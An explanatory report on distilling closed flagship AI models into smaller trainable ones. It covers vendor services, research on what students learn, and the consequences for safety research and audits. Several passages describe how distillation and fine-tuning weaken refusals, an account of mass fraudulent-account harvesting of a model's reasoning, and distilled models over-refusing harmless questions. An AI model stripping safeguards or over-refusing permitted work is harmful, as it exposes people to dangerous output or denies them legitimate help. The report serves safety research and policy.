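Customers who can't fine-tune a flagship can use it to generate training data for a smaller model. This technique, distillation, is the closest substitute for tuning the flagship, and OpenAI, Amazon and Google have each sold it as a service. Other customers put more into the prompt, connect the model to documents and tools, or move to open-weight models. Safety researchers have fewer options, because they often want to study the closed model itself.

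### How Google's distillation service works

Google opened early access to its distillation service on 8 May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. That was the day after OpenAI announced the closure of its fine-tuning platform. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* lists a single pair of models. The teacher is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which customers could not fine-tune, and the student, Gemini 2.5 Flash, trains on its answers.

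The accountant with the difficult tax questions would use it like this:

1. She asks Google to add her project to an allowlist. Access lasts 30 days at first.
2. She uploads a file of questions without answers. Google recommends at least 1,000 and accepts up to 50,000.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers each question four times by default, so 1,000 questions produce 4,000 responses. Each has a final answer and the "raw thoughts", the model's hidden reasoning.
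4. Google trains Gemini 2.5 Flash on both, by default with four passes through the data.
5. She receives the finished model and ten copies saved during training. She tests them on questions she kept back, and compares the results with untuned Flash and with Pro.

This solves the problem she had with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which would have taught the model to skip its reasoning. Flash learns from Pro's reasoning, and Google doesn't need to show her that reasoning because it generates the responses and trains Flash in a single job.

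The shop with the support tickets would do worse. Its staff send complaints about cancelled orders to refunds. Without that rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro would label many of them "billing", and Flash would learn the mistake. The service doesn't use the staff's 500 labels, which are the shop's most valuable data. The shop could put the rule in its instructions to the teacher, but only if someone had noticed it and written it down.

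The service also handles only text, without images or calls to software tools, so it can't be used for many agents. Customers can now use supervised fine-tuning instead to tune a much newer student, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google opened this option as a preview in June 2026 and made it generally available on 19 October, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*.

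### OpenAI's and Amazon's versions

OpenAI had offered a simpler option since 1 October 2024. *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) describes how customers can store answers from GPT-4o or o1-preview and use them to fine-tune GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had released o1-preview less than three weeks earlier and never opened it to fine-tuning. The stored answers did not include o1-preview's hidden reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) called the offer mostly a usability improvement and a "minor rebranding" of fine-tuning. He was right that it depended on the existing fine-tuning service, and it can't outlast that service because customers need a model they can train on the stored answers.

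Amazon's service is more flexible about data. AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock* explains that a customer can supply prompts or reuse logs of the teacher's past answers. The customer can also add labelled examples for the teacher to imitate, which would help the shop. AWS may then generate similar prompts, expand the training set to as many as 15,000 prompt-response pairs, and charge for the teacher's extra answers. In the best cases AWS advertises, distilled models are 75 per cent cheaper and lose less than 2 per cent accuracy on tasks such as answering from retrieved documents.

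When Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation became generally available in May 2025, its teacher models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now generally available* (2025). By September 2026, AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation* described distillation as "not currently available for Anthropic models", with no date for its return. AWS gave no reason, but the most likely one is that Claude 3 Haiku, the only Claude model customers could train, had reached end of life.

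### What the student learns

A weaker model can learn a lot from a stronger model's written reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports experiments in which Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, was trained on worked solutions from recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 0.8 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.4 per cent. The advantage was much smaller on harder competition problems, where the model scored 12 to 16 per cent with worked solutions and 11 per cent without. The starting score of under 1 per cent on the school problems also suggests that part of the gain there came from learning how to lay out an answer.

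Facts can be harder to pass on. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested this with invented facts so that they knew exactly what each model had learned. Each fact was a random table that turned two digits into a third, which a model could only memorise. The students began with 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, using each result in the next step. Tang and Yang then taught one teacher five extra tables and another to solve branching problems, in which a model works out separate results and combines them later.

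The branching skill transferred to the students. Averaged over four models, they solved 79 per cent of branching problems with structures they had never seen, compared with under 1 per cent for a control group. The students mostly did not learn the extra tables, getting 13 per cent of single look-ups right and under 1 per cent of problems that chained several look-ups together. On real tests, the same method raised mathematics scores by 6.5 percentage points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

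The result depends on how training measures error. Tang and Yang used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher shows, at each step, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. Training then reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities, measured as:

reverse KL = Σ *p*(student) · log [*p*(student) / *p*(teacher)]

This sum weights each token by the student's own probability, so a correct answer that the student would almost never write has little influence. The alternative weights by the teacher's probability:

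forward KL = Σ *p*(teacher) · log [*p*(teacher) / *p*(student)]

Suppose the student gives the right digit a probability of 1 per cent and the teacher gives it 99 per cent, and each spreads the rest evenly over the other nine digits. The forward version then pushes the right digit's score up about eleven times as hard as the reverse version does. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward version, the students learned far more of the new facts.

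Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, as in OpenAI's offer, is close to the forward version, so the student should learn some facts, at least those that appear in the answers. But it may still get worse at recalling other facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports that, at an earlier stage of training, both versions improved reasoning but weakened factual recall. A customer should probably expect a student that reasons more like the flagship but still needs to look up facts.

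### The teacher's refusals

Refusals also transfer poorly from one model to another, even when the training is meant to teach them. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three open-weight models on its safe answers. After training, the share of jailbreaks that worked rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent on a small Gemma model and from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent on a Qwen model. It also rose slightly on a Llama model, but that could have been chance.

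About a third of o1-mini's answers discussed borderline subjects carefully rather than refusing. Removing these answers from the training data reduced the damage, and for two models reversed it. Small models may therefore be unable to safely copy a flagship model's skill at handling delicate questions.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that harmless data can also weaken a student's refusals, which matches the results for ordinary fine-tuning. Other effects are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that under one kind of attack, distilled reasoning models leaked private details in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent for ordinary instruction-trained models. But the distilled models also refused 32 per cent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5 per cent for the ordinary models.

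### What a closed flagship still protects

A developer that withholds only its flagship from fine-tuning restricts customers less than it might seem, because they can still transfer much of the flagship's skill at a narrow task to a model they are allowed to train.

Withholding fine-tuning partly protects whatever the flagship refuses to write. A malicious customer who fine-tuned the flagship successfully would have all its ability without its refusals. If he distils it instead, the flagship still refuses his dangerous questions, the developer can still monitor what he asks, and he gets only a smaller model. However, harmless examples can still teach the smaller model to reason, and he can remove its refusals separately. Tang and Yang's results suggest that he would often have to find the specialised facts elsewhere.

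Withholding fine-tuning protects much less against competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of this required a fine-tuning service. This is Anthropic's own account, which it also used to argue for export controls, but it indicates how much data competitors can collect through ordinary access.

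Anthropic added that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. It published no tests of this claim, though the results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with it.

### Documents and tools

Many customers don't need to train anything. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for each request and puts the most relevant ones into the prompt. For each new ticket, the shop could find the five most similar old tickets and add them to the prompt with the staff's labels. At 150 tokens each, they would add 750 tokens, compared with 75,000 for all 500 tickets. The prompt for a complaint about a cancelled order would include earlier complaints marked "refunds", so the model could infer the unwritten rule. The shop could do this with a flagship model and keep the same collection when the model changes.

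For the accountant, retrieval could supply the current tax rules, and a calculator could do the sums. Neither would make the model better at working out which rules apply.

A newer method combines retrieval with distillation. In *Artifact Distillation* (2026), a strong model writes notes containing reusable know-how, and a small model looks them up while it works. This doesn't change the small model's weights, so the know-how is easy to inspect and correct. A note helps when it applies to many problems and supplies a step the small model is missing. A bigger gap between the two models didn't predict a bigger benefit.

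Sawers reports that Rinat Abdullin, the consultant who agreed with OpenAI's reasons for closing its fine-tuning service, thinks the common form of retrieval is dying out along with fine-tuning.

### Companies that train their own

Companies that want to change a model's weights can use an open-weight model. In 2026 the cloud company Crusoe began selling a service that tunes models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss and lets customers download the resulting weights, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*. Customers can then run the tuned model anywhere, for as long as they like, but they have to check its safety themselves and decide when to replace it.

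OpenHands, which makes a coding agent, often uses reinforcement learning to train models for tasks where a user points to particular files or functions. Its researchers used to run their own cluster and spent "days to weeks" managing and debugging it. After moving to Snowflake's service, they could spend all their time on experiments, they said in Snowflake's announcement. This is a customer testimonial in an advertisement, but it shows how much work a company takes on when it leaves a hosted service.

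Customers who leave a closed model's fine-tuning service can still use the flagship as a teacher, meaning that it produces training data for another model. InstaLILY AI built a search engine for PartsTown, whose catalogue holds more than five million spare parts. InstaLILY needed millions of labelled examples, which people would have taken far too long to write, so it used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher, according to Google.

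### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Much of the evidence on how fine-tuning affects safety came from outsiders who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Qi and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Betley and colleagues' discovery of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and Bowen and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's checks all depended on it. Most of this work needed only the access any paying customer had.

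OpenAI has shut down fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models and will shut down fine-tuned GPT-4o models in January 2027. The papers about these models, the training files and the recorded answers will remain, but nobody will be able to ask the models new questions, add a control group or repeat the training with a different random starting point.

Fraser and colleagues couldn't tell why GPT-4o mini had become safer after fine-tuning on harmless data. Schreiber and Goldstein report only one run for GPT-4o. A second would have been useful, because their results for several other models changed noticeably between runs.

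Researchers also had trouble planning around the shutdowns. Early in 2026 a customer, Ash_Alliants, asked in *With gpt-4o being deprecated* what would happen to tuned versions of GPT-4o. Another participant had made a list of shut-off dates and, without an official date for tuned versions of one GPT-3.5 Turbo model, had tentatively put down 2029, but those versions lasted only until October 2026.

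Distillation research is less vulnerable to model shutdowns if the student is an open-weight model. The same participant's list gives October 2025 as o1-mini's shutdown date, so no one can repeat Zhang and colleagues' experiment from the beginning. But as long as someone keeps o1-mini's answers, anyone can train the same students on them again.

### Do open-weight models fill the gap?

Open-weight models are probably an adequate substitute for most research on fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein measured a larger effect in the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 than in GPT-4o. Open weights also allow experiments that no hosted service allowed. Researchers can stop training at any point, or look for where a model represents refusal internally. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes how to weaken or strengthen a model's refusals by changing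 its internal state directly. Researchers can then precisely vary how unsafe a teacher model is and measure how much of the change reaches its students.

A result from an open-weight model may not carry over to the closed model. Fine-tuning made Fraser and colleagues' small open-weight models less safe, but it made GPT-4o mini safer. The difference may come from OpenAI's safeguards rather than the model, but customers use the two together.

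Open-weight models also lag in ability. In May 2026 the best one was about ten points behind GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index. If a danger appears only above a certain level of ability, researchers can't study it in a model below that level.

### Tuning access for outside evaluators

These limits matter most for outside organisations that check flagship models for dangers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read the answers. They also need to examine a model's internals and fine-tune it, because fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't. Developers could allow this through a secure interface without handing over the weights.

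OpenAI's 2025 work on gpt-oss suggests that auditors who can't fine-tune a model may misjudge what it can do. Wallace and colleagues trained the model further to bring out its ability in biology. An auditor with only the finished model would have seen many refusals and could have underestimated that ability.

However, in the same case, OpenAI did the training itself, and SecureBio ran some of the tests on the result. Few outside evaluators could have trained the model as thoroughly. This suggests that a developer can often give evaluators a better test model than they could make through a fine-tuning service. But the evaluators have to trust that the developer tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, and a developer about to release a product has a reason not to try too hard.

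A public fine-tuning service was never a good solution for these evaluators because it blocks the models they most need to examine, as Bowen and colleagues found with GPT-4o. The private beta for GPT-5 is a better precedent because OpenAI chose the participants and worked closely with them. Evaluators would need the same access, plus permission to keep a model that fails the safety tests until they have measured what it can do.
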